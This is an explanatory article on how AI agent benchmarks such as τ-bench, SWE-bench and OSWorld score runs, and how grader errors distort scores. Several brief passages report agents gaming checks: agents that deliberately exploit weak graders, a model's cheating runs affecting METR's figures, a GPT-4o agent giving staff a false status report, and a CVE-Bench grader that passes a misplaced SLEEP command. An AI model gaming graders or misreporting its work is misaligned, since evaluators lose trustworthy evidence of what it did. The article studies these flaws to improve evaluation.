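# Judging AI agents by their outcomes: how success is scored and what the scores miss

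## Agents, runs, end states and verdicts

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools and a control loop, which let it work toward a goal over many steps. It might query a database, edit a file or send a message, then read the result and choose its next step. Developers and outside evaluators judge agents mostly by results. They set a task, let the agent work, inspect the end state of its surroundings, and record a success or a failure. A benchmark is a set of such tasks with an agreed scoring method. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. A single run can include thousands of actions, but the verdict is usually only success or failure. How much evaluators can learn about an agent from these verdicts depends on how they produce each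 one and what they infer from it.

### The parts of an evaluation

The word "agent" has no standard definition, and Lassiter and Bent (2026) argue in *Defining AI Agents* that this makes research on agents harder to compare and reproduce. Defining terms by the components they cover avoids most of the confusion. *Transect* (2026), a paper on long agent evaluations, uses "model" for the static network weights, "agent" for a model with tools it can use in an environment, and "system" for the agent plus the surrounding infrastructure, such as monitors.

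A language model by itself only turns text into text. The scaffold makes an agent of it: the prompts, the tools, and the loop that carries out the model's tool calls and feeds the results back. A task consists of a starting environment, an instruction and criteria for success. The harness is the infrastructure that hosts the agent, logs its steps and calls the grader. One attempt at one task is a run. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations, actions and messages in a run, and the end state is the condition of the environment when the run stops. A grader, which may be a script, a test suite, a judging model or a person, turns the run into a verdict. If the verdict $v_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score over $N$ runs is usually just the average:

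$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i$$

Names vary from group to group. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial", a trajectory a "transcript", an end state an "outcome" and the scaffold an "agent harness", which is easy to confuse with the evaluation harness. The guide also points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and model together. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, introducing their 2026 paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, add that evaluators therefore have trouble tracing an agent's improvement or decline to one component.

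### A refund request from message to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service tasks for a shop and an airline. The agent has tools to read and write a database and a written policy to follow. A second language model plays the customer, using instructions the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the single final state that the task's author marked as correct, and checks whether the agent's messages contain any facts the customer needed.

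Imagine a small airline that runs an agent on the same plan. The agent can look up, change, cancel and refund bookings, and its policy has four rules:

- Ask for the booking reference and surname before discussing a booking.
- Refund a flight in full if the airline cancelled it, or if the customer cancels within 24 hours of purchase. Otherwise refund only refundable fares.
- Pay refunds to the card that bought the ticket.
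- Before changing, cancelling or refunding anything, tell the customer exactly what will happen and wait for a yes.

A customer, Ms Okafor, has a non-refundable return ticket, with a $210 flight out on Friday and a $180 flight back on Sunday. The airline has cancelled the Sunday flight, and she writes to ask for a refund for that flight. In the goal state, which the task's author wrote in advance, the Sunday flight is off the booking, $180 has been refunded to her card, and the Friday flight is unchanged.

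The harness loads a fresh copy of the database and delivers Ms Okafor's message. The scaffold passes it to the model with the policy and descriptions of the tools. The model's first output is a request for her reference and surname. After she answers, the model outputs a call to the lookup tool, which the scaffold executes. The record shows that her fare is non-refundable but that the airline cancelled the Sunday flight, which entitles her to a refund under the policy. The agent tells her that it will take the Sunday flight off her booking, refund $180 to her card and leave the Friday flight unchanged, and asks whether to go ahead. She agrees. The agent makes two more tool calls, one to cancel the flight and one to refund it, and each changes the database. The agent writes that her refund is on its way, she thanks it, and the run stops. The grader compares the database with the goal state,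 finds no difference and returns a 1.

The harness has logged all of this, but the verdict depends only on the database. If the agent had broken the fourth rule by refunding her without asking the question, the database and the verdict would have been the same. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a pass under their own scoring rule may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful conversation, since an agent could process a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

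### The agent's report, the end state and the customer's wish

People can mean different things by "the result" of Ms Okafor's run. One is the agent's closing message, where it claims that a refund is coming. Another is the row in the refunds table, which counts as the refund in the airline's records. A third is the $180 she wanted on her card, though no such money exists in a test.

Grading the end state guards against false reports by the agent. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, if an agent announces Ms Okafor's refund after a failed tool call, the database has no refund row, and comparing it with the goal state reveals the failure. There is no similar check that the goal state matches what she wants, because it is the task writer's judgement of what someone with her request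 ought to end up with. She might have preferred a seat on Monday's flight if anyone had mentioned one, but the goal state doesn't account for that.

Yao and colleagues print in full a trajectory in which an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o made one true report and one false one, and missed the goal state. A simulated customer wanted to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order, and the shop's policy allowed one exchange per order. The agent exchanged the keyboard straight away and truthfully reported that it had done so, but this was only half of what the customer wanted. When it tried to exchange the thermostat, the tool returned an error, because the first exchange had changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The agent then passed the customer to human staff with a note that wrongly gave the status as "delivered". The goal state had both items in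 a single exchange, which the run did not achieve.

### Why evaluators grade results

Judging AI systems by their outcomes predates agents. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, needed a way to tell whether the AI projects it funded were making progress. It used the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building a solution, and unseen data for scoring it.

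For a program that reads handwritten digits, one of their examples, this leaves little out, because the program only turns an image into a digit, which can be compared with the correct label. The same holds for a language model that answers one exam question. It may be right for poor reasons, but it takes no actions between reading the question and answering it. An agent does act along the way. While working on Ms Okafor's refund, it could have opened other passengers' records, or cancelled the Friday flight by mistake and then restored it. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (2026) accordingly treats an agent as a behaving system, whose failures include missed tool calls and weak recovery from errors as well as bad answers.

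El Filali and Bedar (2026) observe in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that an agent's input includes the tools' interfaces and the initial state of the environment as well as the instruction. A failure may therefore come from an ambiguous task or a broken harness, even when nothing is wrong with the agent.

Evaluators applied the method to agents anyway, for good reasons. Comparing two databases takes almost no effort, while a person needs time to read a long trajectory. Evaluators can check agents with different models and scaffolds against the same goal state, so the scores are comparable. Agents can also pass by different routes, whether they cancel before or after refunding and whether they make three tool calls or nine. Yao and colleagues found that trajectories varied so much that judging them would often require customers to say whether the agent had solved their problem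 and experts to say whether it had followed the rules. They instead put the human effort in beforehand, by writing tasks with only one correct final database. Anthropic's engineers came to a similar view from practice. Tests that required particular tool calls in a particular order proved brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers had not foreseen.

Some would go further and say that only outcomes matter, since an agent that finds an unexpected shortcut has shown some ability. Kirgis and colleagues reply that this confuses evaluation with deployment. An airline that has already paid Ms Okafor may not much care how the agent got there. But if the airline is deciding whether to hand over ten thousand more customers, it is using her run as a sample of the agent's behaviour, and how the agent succeeded helps show whether it would still succeed if the tools or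 circumstances changed slightly. The reply seems right wherever people read a score as a forecast, as they do with most benchmark scores.

### From a score to an expectation

Suppose the airline's agent passes 82 percent of its tests and a manager concludes that it can take over the refund desk. The manager has made several inferences at once:

1. The verdicts are right: each end state met the task's criteria, or missed them, as the grader recorded.
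2. The intended results came about: meeting the criteria amounted to giving the customer what the task was for.
3. The agent has the capability: it can do this kind of work across a range of situations, and did not pass by luck or by some route peculiar to the test.
4. It will do the same in new situations, with real customers and bookings that nobody tested.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. If the grader compares amounts as text and marks "180" wrong against "180.00", Ms Okafor has a correct refund from a competent agent, but the verdict is wrong. If whoever wrote the task forgot the rule about flights the airline cancels and specified a goal state with no refund, the grader compares the states correctly but rewards agents that refuse her the refund. A missing capability is harder to notice. An agent that refunds everyone who asks will satisfy Ms Okafor and earn a correct verdict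 on her test without applying the policy. Another agent may apply the policy properly in every tested case but give in when a real customer argues for half an hour, which none of the simulated customers did.

The usual terms for the two parts of this chain come from *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963), a work on experiments in education. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings and measurements the effect generalizes to. Campbell and Stanley considered internal validity the minimum needed to interpret an experiment, and they thought no one could ever completely settle the question of external validity.

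Kirgis and colleagues apply the terms internal and external validity to agents. A benchmark has internal validity if its scores reflect the capability the evaluators set out to measure, and external validity if that capability carries over to real use. They consider safe deployment separately, since an agent can reach correct results by unacceptable means. Their sense of "internal" is looser than the original, because a benchmark run doesn't need a treatment or a control group. It is close to what *Transect* calls construct validity.

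In the manager's chain, internal validity covers the steps from verdict to capability, and external validity covers the step to new situations. The intended result involves both kinds of validity, because whether the goal state captures what Ms Okafor wanted is a question about the test, while whether a refund row becomes money on a real card depends on a payment system outside the test.

The boundary also depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Kirgis and colleagues describe a cyber-attack benchmark with a budget so tight that it stops the agent early. If the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for such attacks, the budget damages internal validity. If it is meant to measure only this model with this scaffold on this budget, the measurement may be sound, and the problem is that an attacker could spend more than the benchmark allows.

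Campbell and Stanley warned that features of a study that strengthen internal validity often weaken external validity, and vice versa. The airline tasks in the benchmark by Yao and colleagues are an example. The team repeatedly ran test conversations and revised each simulated customer's instructions until they were confident that only one final database could be right. This makes the verdicts more dependable, but it also makes the tasks less like real customer service, where staff sometimes have to find out what a customer wants.

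The manager's conclusion needs assumptions as well as a measurement. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form as $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that a measurement $M$ supports an inference $I$ only together with assumptions $A$, each of which needs evidence. They write about benchmarks for prediction, where a model labels fixed data, but the form fits agents as well. Three assumptions are enough to expect a similar score on further cases from the same source: the test cases are independent of the model, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are plenty of them. A conclusion about the task in general needs an argument that the benchmark captures what matters in the task, and no number of test cases can supply that argument. Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, an image from the measurement theorist Michael Kane, because one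 failed inference may be enough to undo the conclusion.

Sound spans may also fail to meet. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes this as

$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

Good grounds for the inferences $C_1$ and $C_2$ are not by themselves good grounds for chaining them, because the agent, the population or the conditions may change between the two. Suppose a benchmark shows that the airline's agent, working alone, refunds simulated customers correctly, and a trial at the airline shows that real customers are content when staff approve each refund before it goes out. Even if both findings are sound, they do not show that the agent can refund real customers unsupervised, because neither the benchmark nor the trial involved an unsupervised agent serving real customers.

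## How a run is scored as a success or a failure

The manager's inferences start from a list of ones and zeros, which a grader assigns using only the evidence it receives. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lists the evidence used in several current benchmarks. For customer service tasks, it is the messages and the database before and after the run. For software repairs, it is the repaired code, and for command-line work, it is the files left on the machine. An action that doesn't show up in this evidence cannot change the score, however much it matters to the customer.

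### Comparing the final database with a goal state

In the airline and shop tasks of Yao and colleagues, each task's author lists the tool calls they consider correct, and a program runs those calls on a fresh copy of the database to produce the goal state. For Ms Okafor, the calls are the cancellation and the refund. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the term "final-state evaluation" for grading against such a state.

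The grader also searches the agent's messages for any facts the customer needed. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that a run must pass both checks, so the verdict is a product:

$$v = v_{\text{database}} \times v_{\text{messages}}$$

*A Matter of TASTE* notes that this scoring leaves out efficiency, progress along the way and the quality of the conversation. It also has a flaw when the policy forbids a request. The correct response is to refuse, so the goal state is the same as the starting state, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent that returns nothing will pass.

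A successor, *$\tau^2$-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), adds technical support for phones, where the simulated customer also has tools, such as one that switches off airplane mode on a simulated phone. It builds these tasks from small faults. Each fault has a function that causes it, a tool call that repairs it, and an assertion that tests one condition in the final state, such as whether the phone has service. Combining the faults gave 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirmed that the repairs satisfied every assertion and that no task was solved until all its repairs were done.

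The grader for telephone support runs only these assertions and does not compare whole databases. Graders for other τ²-bench tasks can check the conversation against a description of something that should have happened, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", or require the trajectory to include every tool call in the reference solution. Requiring those calls makes the grading brittle, as Anthropic's engineers found with such tests.

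Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, released τ³-bench in March 2026. This version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark corrects many older tasks and adds voice calls and banking. A banking run succeeds if the right updates reach the database, such as an opened dispute or a frozen card, however convincing the agent sounds. The maintainers now mark the original code as outdated, but researchers still use the older tasks. Zhang and colleagues test on τ²-bench, and *J-tau* (2026) presents a Japanese version but warns that some of the English tasks remain invalid.

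A further extension, *$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), has a model build a customer service agent from a company's records, then deploys that agent to simulated customers and counts its successes. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 working in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 23.9 percent of the simulations, against 82.2 percent for a reference agent written by experts.

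### Running hidden tests on repaired code

Programmers can fix the same bug in many ways, so a software task rarely has a single correct end state. *SWE-bench* therefore grades how the repaired program behaves. To build it, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept the accepted ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each human fix and discarded the task if no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

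The agent receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix. When it stops, the grader applies its patch (the file listing its changes) and runs two sets of tests, which OpenAI describes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The tests in set $F$ fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The tests in set $P$ passed already and should go on passing, which protects the rest of the program. The agent sees neither set. If $r_j$ is 1 when test $j$ passes and 0 when it fails, the verdict on a patch that applies is

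$$v = \prod_{j \in F \cup P} r_j$$

An average task has about 9 tests in $F$ and 121 tests in all. A patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature gets a 0, the same as an empty patch. The score doesn't reflect how readable the code is or any behaviour the tests don't cover.

Later benchmarks have mostly kept this rule and changed the tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks each reviewed by three software engineers, was for a time a standard measure for new models. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it because many of its tests rejected correct repairs and models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken.

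Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but Zhang and colleagues still use 138 of its tasks, after checking the official tests against repairs they knew to be right or wrong. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists further descendants for other programming languages, for issues that include images, and for adding features to a codebase.

### Checking files, pages and applications

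WebArena gives agents tasks on working copies of websites, and OSWorld gives them tasks on a desktop computer inside a virtual machine. These environments contain far more than one database, so each task comes with a script that checks a few chosen places. After a WebArena task that changes a site, the script can open the page where the change should appear and check for specific content. An OSWorld script might fetch a spreadsheet and compare it with a correct copy, or read a browser's settings.

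Terminal-Bench, where agents work at a command line, uses similar scripts to inspect the files left at the end of a run. Its maintainers number the versions of each task so that they can re-grade old runs when a task changes. A recorded failure can therefore become a success, or the reverse, without the agent running again. The benchmark has also changed quickly, and Zhang and colleagues already use version 4.0.

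Suppose the airline's grader were a script that checked only for a $180 refund and the removal of the Sunday flight. It would pass an agent that had also cancelled Ms Okafor's Friday flight. A comparison of the whole database would catch this, but it would also fail an agent that had left a harmless note on her booking. Zhu and colleagues say that a check of the end state should cover parts of the environment that the agent had no reason to touch, and should accept every state that a successful agent could leave. Listing all the acceptable states becomes harder as the grader covers more of the environment.

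### Matching a short answer

GAIA's questions may take a lot of searching but have short answers, such as a name or a number. The grader compares the agent's answer with the reference, ignoring differences such as capitalization. It checks nothing else, so a lucky guess scores the same as a correct answer found through careful searching.

GAIA compares the whole answer. Other graders only check that the reply contains the reference text, as WebArena does for some tasks and Yao and colleagues do for the facts a customer needed. Zhu and colleagues warn that comparing whole strings may reject an equivalent expression or an answer with a few extra words, while searching for the reference text may accept replies that should fail. For example, "your fare is not refundable" contains "refundable", and an agent that lists every possible answer will include the right one. Telling the agent what format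 to use makes the comparison more reliable, but then the test partly measures whether the agent follows formatting instructions.

In 2025 Zhu and colleagues counted GAIA and WebArena among 17 widely used agent benchmarks.

### Asking a model or a person

Some tasks, such as writing a report or replying to a complaint, have neither a reference state nor a short correct answer. Evaluators often give the results to another language model with a rubric, a written list of criteria. This judging model can score each result by itself. El Filali and Bedar note that it can also choose the better of two results, and they warn that its verdicts inherit its biases.

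A rubric can also be a sequence of decisions. Kirgis and colleagues used two models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault in airline runs that the benchmark had marked as failures. Each model received the transcripts, the policy and the answer key. The first step in the rubric was to look for a clear breach of an explicit rule. If there was one, the failure was real and the review could end there. Otherwise, the next step was to judge whether the agent had reasonably followed the customer's instructions. Where the policy was ambiguous, small deviations counted as compliance.

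The verdict still depends on what the judging model receives. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a case in which two judging models gave a plausible answer 0.85 or more, although the log showed that the agent had never retrieved the document on which the answer depended. Flynt's grader, a program that checks the log against rules about which evidence the agent must consult, gave the run 0. This is a single case, but a judging model that receives only the answer cannot tell where it came from.

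Flynt argues that even a log isn't enough. To decide whether an agent used only evidence it was allowed to use, a judging model would also need the access rules and the documents' dates. Once someone has written those in a machine-readable form, a program can do the check and the model is unnecessary. This is a good argument when the question is about access or timing, but it doesn't help with style or persuasiveness, which Flynt deliberately leaves out.

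Zhang and colleagues combine the two approaches by having a model write a grading program before any agent has attempted the task. When the database can settle a question, the program must use it rather than what the agent wrote. They also use a refund example to show why a task's wording is not enough to grade it. Company policy requires the agent to ask for confirmation first and report back afterwards, but neither requirement appears in the customer's request.

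People can judge finished work without criteria written in advance. In GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade each result as a whole. OpenAI acknowledges that this takes a lot of resources. El Filali and Bedar consider expert judgement the best form of human evaluation but too slow and expensive for constant use, so teams mostly use it to check cheaper graders. Asking many ordinary users which of two answers they prefer costs less, but they may favour long or confident answers over accurate ones. Unless reviewers also read the log, they judge the work without knowing how the agent produced it.

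### One refund under three graders

Suppose the airline grades Ms Okafor's refund in three ways. A program compares the database with the goal state. A judging model reads the conversation, the tool calls and the policy, and passes the run only if the agent followed all four rules. A supervisor from the refund desk reviews the conversation and the booking and judges whether she would be happy for her own staff to handle a customer this way. In each of the runs below, Ms Okafor ends up with $180 and keeps her Friday flight.

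| What the agent does | State comparison | Judging model | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies her, then refunds $180 without waiting for a yes | Success | Failure | Success |
| Follows every rule, but pays two refunds of $90 | Failure | Success | Success |
| Follows every rule, but asks for her reference four times and takes 40 minutes | Success | Success | Failure |

The missing confirmation doesn't appear in the database. The supervisor overlooks it because Ms Okafor had asked for exactly this refund, although a stricter supervisor might not. Two payments of $90 satisfy the policy and the customer, but they leave two rows in the refunds table where the goal state has one. The third conversation is slow and repetitive, which the policy doesn't forbid, so only the supervisor objects to it.

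The task's author could allow split refunds, and someone could add a line about repeated questions to the rubric. The verdicts would then agree more closely, but someone has to think of each problem first. The supervisor can judge a conversation without that preparation, but another supervisor may judge it differently, and neither could read ten thousand conversations.

### From verdicts to a success rate

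Every grader scores two of these three runs as successes, or 67 percent, but the graders differ on which two. A mean score does not show such differences.

A score also depends on which runs it includes. Epoch AI runs only the 484 of 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it has validated on its own infrastructure, and the 16 missing tasks could shift a score by up to 3.2 percentage points. Princeton HAL's public leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, original)* covers all 50 original airline tasks, and a separate leaderboard covers the 26 without known faults. Evaluators must also decide whether to count a crashed run as a failure, repeat it or leave it out. Those who run each task several times may report, alongside the mean, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds (pass@k) or that all k succeed (pass^k).

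### Partial credit

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an agent that stops one step short gets the same score as one that never starts. On long tasks, where most runs fail somewhere, this discards most of the information. Some benchmarks therefore give partial credit. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) describes one of them, ToolSandbox, which checks for milestones during the run and at the end, and for events that must not happen.

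Suppose a task has $m$ checks, with $c_j$ equal to 1 if the agent passes check $j$, and weights $w_j$ that add up to 1. The partial score $s$ and the all-or-nothing verdict $v$ are then

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j c_j \qquad\qquad v = \prod_{j=1}^{m} c_j$$

Full completion rates and partial scores can differ greatly. OSWorld 2.0 uses both. Claude Opus 4.8 has a full completion rate of 20.6 percent, and GPT-6 Astra has a partial score of 72.6 percent. The two models can't be compared on these figures, because one counts only fully completed tasks and the other gives credit for partial progress.

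Suppose an agent's tasks each have five equally weighted checks, and the agent passes each check 72.6 percent of the time, independently of the others. Its average partial score is 72.6 percent, but it completes a whole task with probability $0.726^5$, or about 20.2 percent. One agent could therefore produce two scores almost identical to the published pair. OSWorld 2.0 may not work this way, but if a completed task earns full partial credit, an agent's completion rate $v$ can't exceed its partial score $s$. In that case, we can conclude from the published figures only that GPT-6 Astra's completion rate is at most 72.6 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's partial score is at least 20.6 percent.

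An agent's success rate can depend heavily on what evaluators count as success. In an early result on SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues found that patches from Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, could be applied to the code in 46.56 percent of tasks but resolved the issue in only 3.79 percent. Counting applicable patches would have shown that the model could produce an edit in the right form, but a patch that applies without fixing the bug doesn't help the person who reported it. Partial credit is useful for tracking progress on tasks that agents cannot yet finish. For a refund desk, the completion rate matters more, because an agent that cancels Ms Okafor's flight but never refunds her has passed half the checks and left her worse off.

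### Time horizons

A mean score also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. If an agent completes every ten-minute task and no ten-hour task, it scores 90 percent on a benchmark with nine short tasks for every long one, and 10 percent if the proportions are reversed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, instead measures how success changes with task length.

METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, by timing people where it can and estimating otherwise. It runs the agent on the tasks and grades every run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a continuous score, it sets a threshold that counts as success. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. For a task that takes a person time $t$, the modelled probability of success is

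$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In its simplest form, the fit picks the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed verdicts $v_i$ most probable, by maximizing

$$\sum_i \left[ v_i \ln p(t_i) + (1 - v_i) \ln\left(1 - p(t_i)\right) \right]$$

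METR also weights the tasks, so that a large group of similar ones does not dominate the result.

Take an agent with a horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 1. The curve gives it an 80 percent chance on a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 20 percent chance on one that takes eight hours. With the same horizon and a $\beta$ of 2, the chances are 94 percent and 6 percent. The horizon for any other probability $p$ is

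$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

so the 80 percent horizon is 30 minutes for the agent with a $\beta$ of 1 and an hour for the agent with a $\beta$ of 2. Someone choosing between them for work that has to be right most of the time would want the second figure, since their 50 percent horizons are identical.

The hours are human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes. It may also fail some shorter tasks. The curve doesn't correct mistakes in how runs were scored. METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depends heavily on how METR counts runs in which the model cheated.

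The fit also needs tasks on both sides of the 50 percent point. If an agent completes nearly every task in the collection, there are too few failures to show where its success rate drops to 50 percent, so the estimate depends on extending the curve beyond the longest tasks tested.

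## When the grader is wrong

Evaluators calculate mean scores, partial scores and time horizons from a grader's verdicts, so mistakes in the verdicts affect all three. A grader can pass an agent that did not do the task (a false pass) or fail one that did (a false failure), and neither mistake is rare. Auditors have found faulty tasks or graders in many of the benchmarks that developers cite when they release a model, and correcting the faults has sometimes doubled a score or changed which model scores highest.

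### What a sound verdict requires

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help developers find such faults. It rests on two conditions. *Task validity* means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the capability that the benchmark targets. *Outcome validity* means that the grader returns a success if and only if the agent has succeeded. Together they link the capability to the verdict:

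$$\text{capability} \iff \text{task success} \iff \text{positive verdict}$$

An agent can succeed without the capability being tested by using a shortcut, or fail despite having it because a website is down. Grading can also err in both directions, as when thin tests pass a faulty repair or a strict string comparison fails a correct answer. No real task meets the conditions perfectly, since capable agents sometimes make mistakes and weak ones sometimes guess correctly, so the conditions work best as a standard for designing tasks.

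The checklist breaks the conditions into practical steps. Developers should clear out data left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them, and write a program that solves each task to prove that a solution exists. They should also investigate odd results from trial runs. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

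Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven lacked task validity, seven lacked outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. Some faults raised scores and others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, ran each program on random numbers but never varied the data's shape or memory layout, which overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. 13 of OSWorld's 46 tasks for the Chrome browser no longer worked because the websites had changed, which understated one agent's performance by 28 points.

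The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. One kind of attack inserts a SLEEP command into a database query and measures the delay. The grader searched the database's log for that command, so an agent could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, even where the database never ran it. This fault inflated performance by 32.5 percent.

### An agent that does nothing

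In 38 percent of Yao and colleagues' airline tasks, the customer wants something the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The goal state for these tasks is therefore an unchanged database.

Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that returns only empty responses. It passed 38 percent of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35 percent. An agent that does nothing scores much lower on the shop tasks, where only 6 percent of requests are impossible.

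Suppose Ms Okafor had asked for a refund on the Friday flight, which her fare doesn't allow. An agent that explained the rule and an agent that ignored her would get the same verdict, because the grader's evidence doesn't include whether the agent looked up the fare or told her the answer. Impossible requests are still worth testing, because real customers make them. A grader could tell the two agents apart by checking the log for the lookup and the reply for the refusal.

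The empty agent's 38 percent is a baseline. An agent that scores 35 percent on this benchmark may have some skill at airline bookings, but its score alone is no evidence of it. Subtracting 38 points from every agent's score would be a mistake, because a competent agent completes the tasks behind those points properly.

### The arithmetic of wrong verdicts

Let $p$ be the share of runs in which an agent really does the task. Let $a$ be the false-pass rate, the share of undone tasks that the grader passes, and $b$ the false-failure rate, the share of completed tasks that it fails. The expected score is

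$$s = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

For the empty agent, $p$ is 0 and $a$ is 0.38, which gives its score of 38 percent. For a more typical case, take an agent that does the task 60 percent of the time, with a false-pass rate of 20 percent and a false-failure rate of 10 percent. In 100 runs, we would expect these verdicts:

| | Graded a success | Graded a failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task done | 54 | 6 | 60 |
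| Task not done | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 62 | 38 | 100 |

The score of 0.62 is close to the true success rate of 0.60 because the two kinds of error almost cancel. However, 8 of the 62 passes (13 percent) and 6 of the 38 failures (16 percent) are wrong. Anyone who used the individual verdicts to find out which customers had received their refunds would be wrong about 14 of them.

If the grader's error rates were the same for every agent, comparisons between agents would mostly still hold. Rearranging the formula gives $s = a + p(1-a-b)$, so a higher $p$ means a higher score as long as $a$ and $b$ add up to less than 1. With the rates above, a true gap of ten points would shrink to seven and a perfect agent would score 90 percent, but agents would still be ranked correctly. An evaluator who knew both rates could calculate the true success rate using $p = (s-a)/(1-a-b)$.

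But error rates depend on the agent as well as the grader. One agent may stay silent when it is confused, which pays off on impossible tasks, while another tries something and changes the database. Some agents also exploit weak graders deliberately. Suppose a second agent does the task 65 percent of the time and has the same false-failure rate of 10 percent, but a false-pass rate of only 5 percent. Its expected score is

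$$0.65 \times 0.9 + 0.35 \times 0.05 = 0.6025$$

The better agent scores 60.25 percent and the worse one 62 percent, so the leaderboard has them in the wrong order.

Running more tests reduces random variation, so the score settles closer to $s$, but the gap between $s$ and $p$ stays the same. The worse of these two agents scores higher about 57 percent of the time with 100 independent runs each, and more than 99 percent of the time with 10,000 runs each. With 10,000 runs, the evaluator will probably also report the difference as statistically significant.

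Letting the agent retry has a similar limit. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), a paper on reviving old software with coding agents, notes that false passes can limit how much repeated sampling improves accuracy. If the airline lets the first agent start again until a check passes, and the agent's chances are the same each time, the check will eventually pass for every customer, but only 54 in 62 of those passes, or 87 percent, will be real.

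### Hidden tests that reject correct repairs

Programmers wrote SWE-bench's hidden tests to check a particular fix for each bug, and other correct fixes may fail them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the six months to February 2026, and OpenAI investigated whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It examined the 138 tasks, out of 500, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they raised.

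The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and required details that the task description left open. For example, the tests for one task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide and covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but the original pull request fixed three and the tests cover all of them. Another 5.1 percent of the tasks had other serious faults.

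OpenAI chose tasks that were hard for a strong model, so the 59.4 percent figure can't be applied to the whole benchmark. That is 82 tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 outside the audit. If no agent could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, not far above the record at the time.

Some models have passed tasks like these, which is also a bad sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Passing this task is better evidence that the model's training data included Django's later code than that the model can repair software.

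False failures also affect research that builds on these verdicts. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR studied whether project maintainers would accept repairs that passed the tests. In the main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed them. METR considered this assumption fairly reasonable, but it is probably wrong for a repair that failed only because of a function's name.

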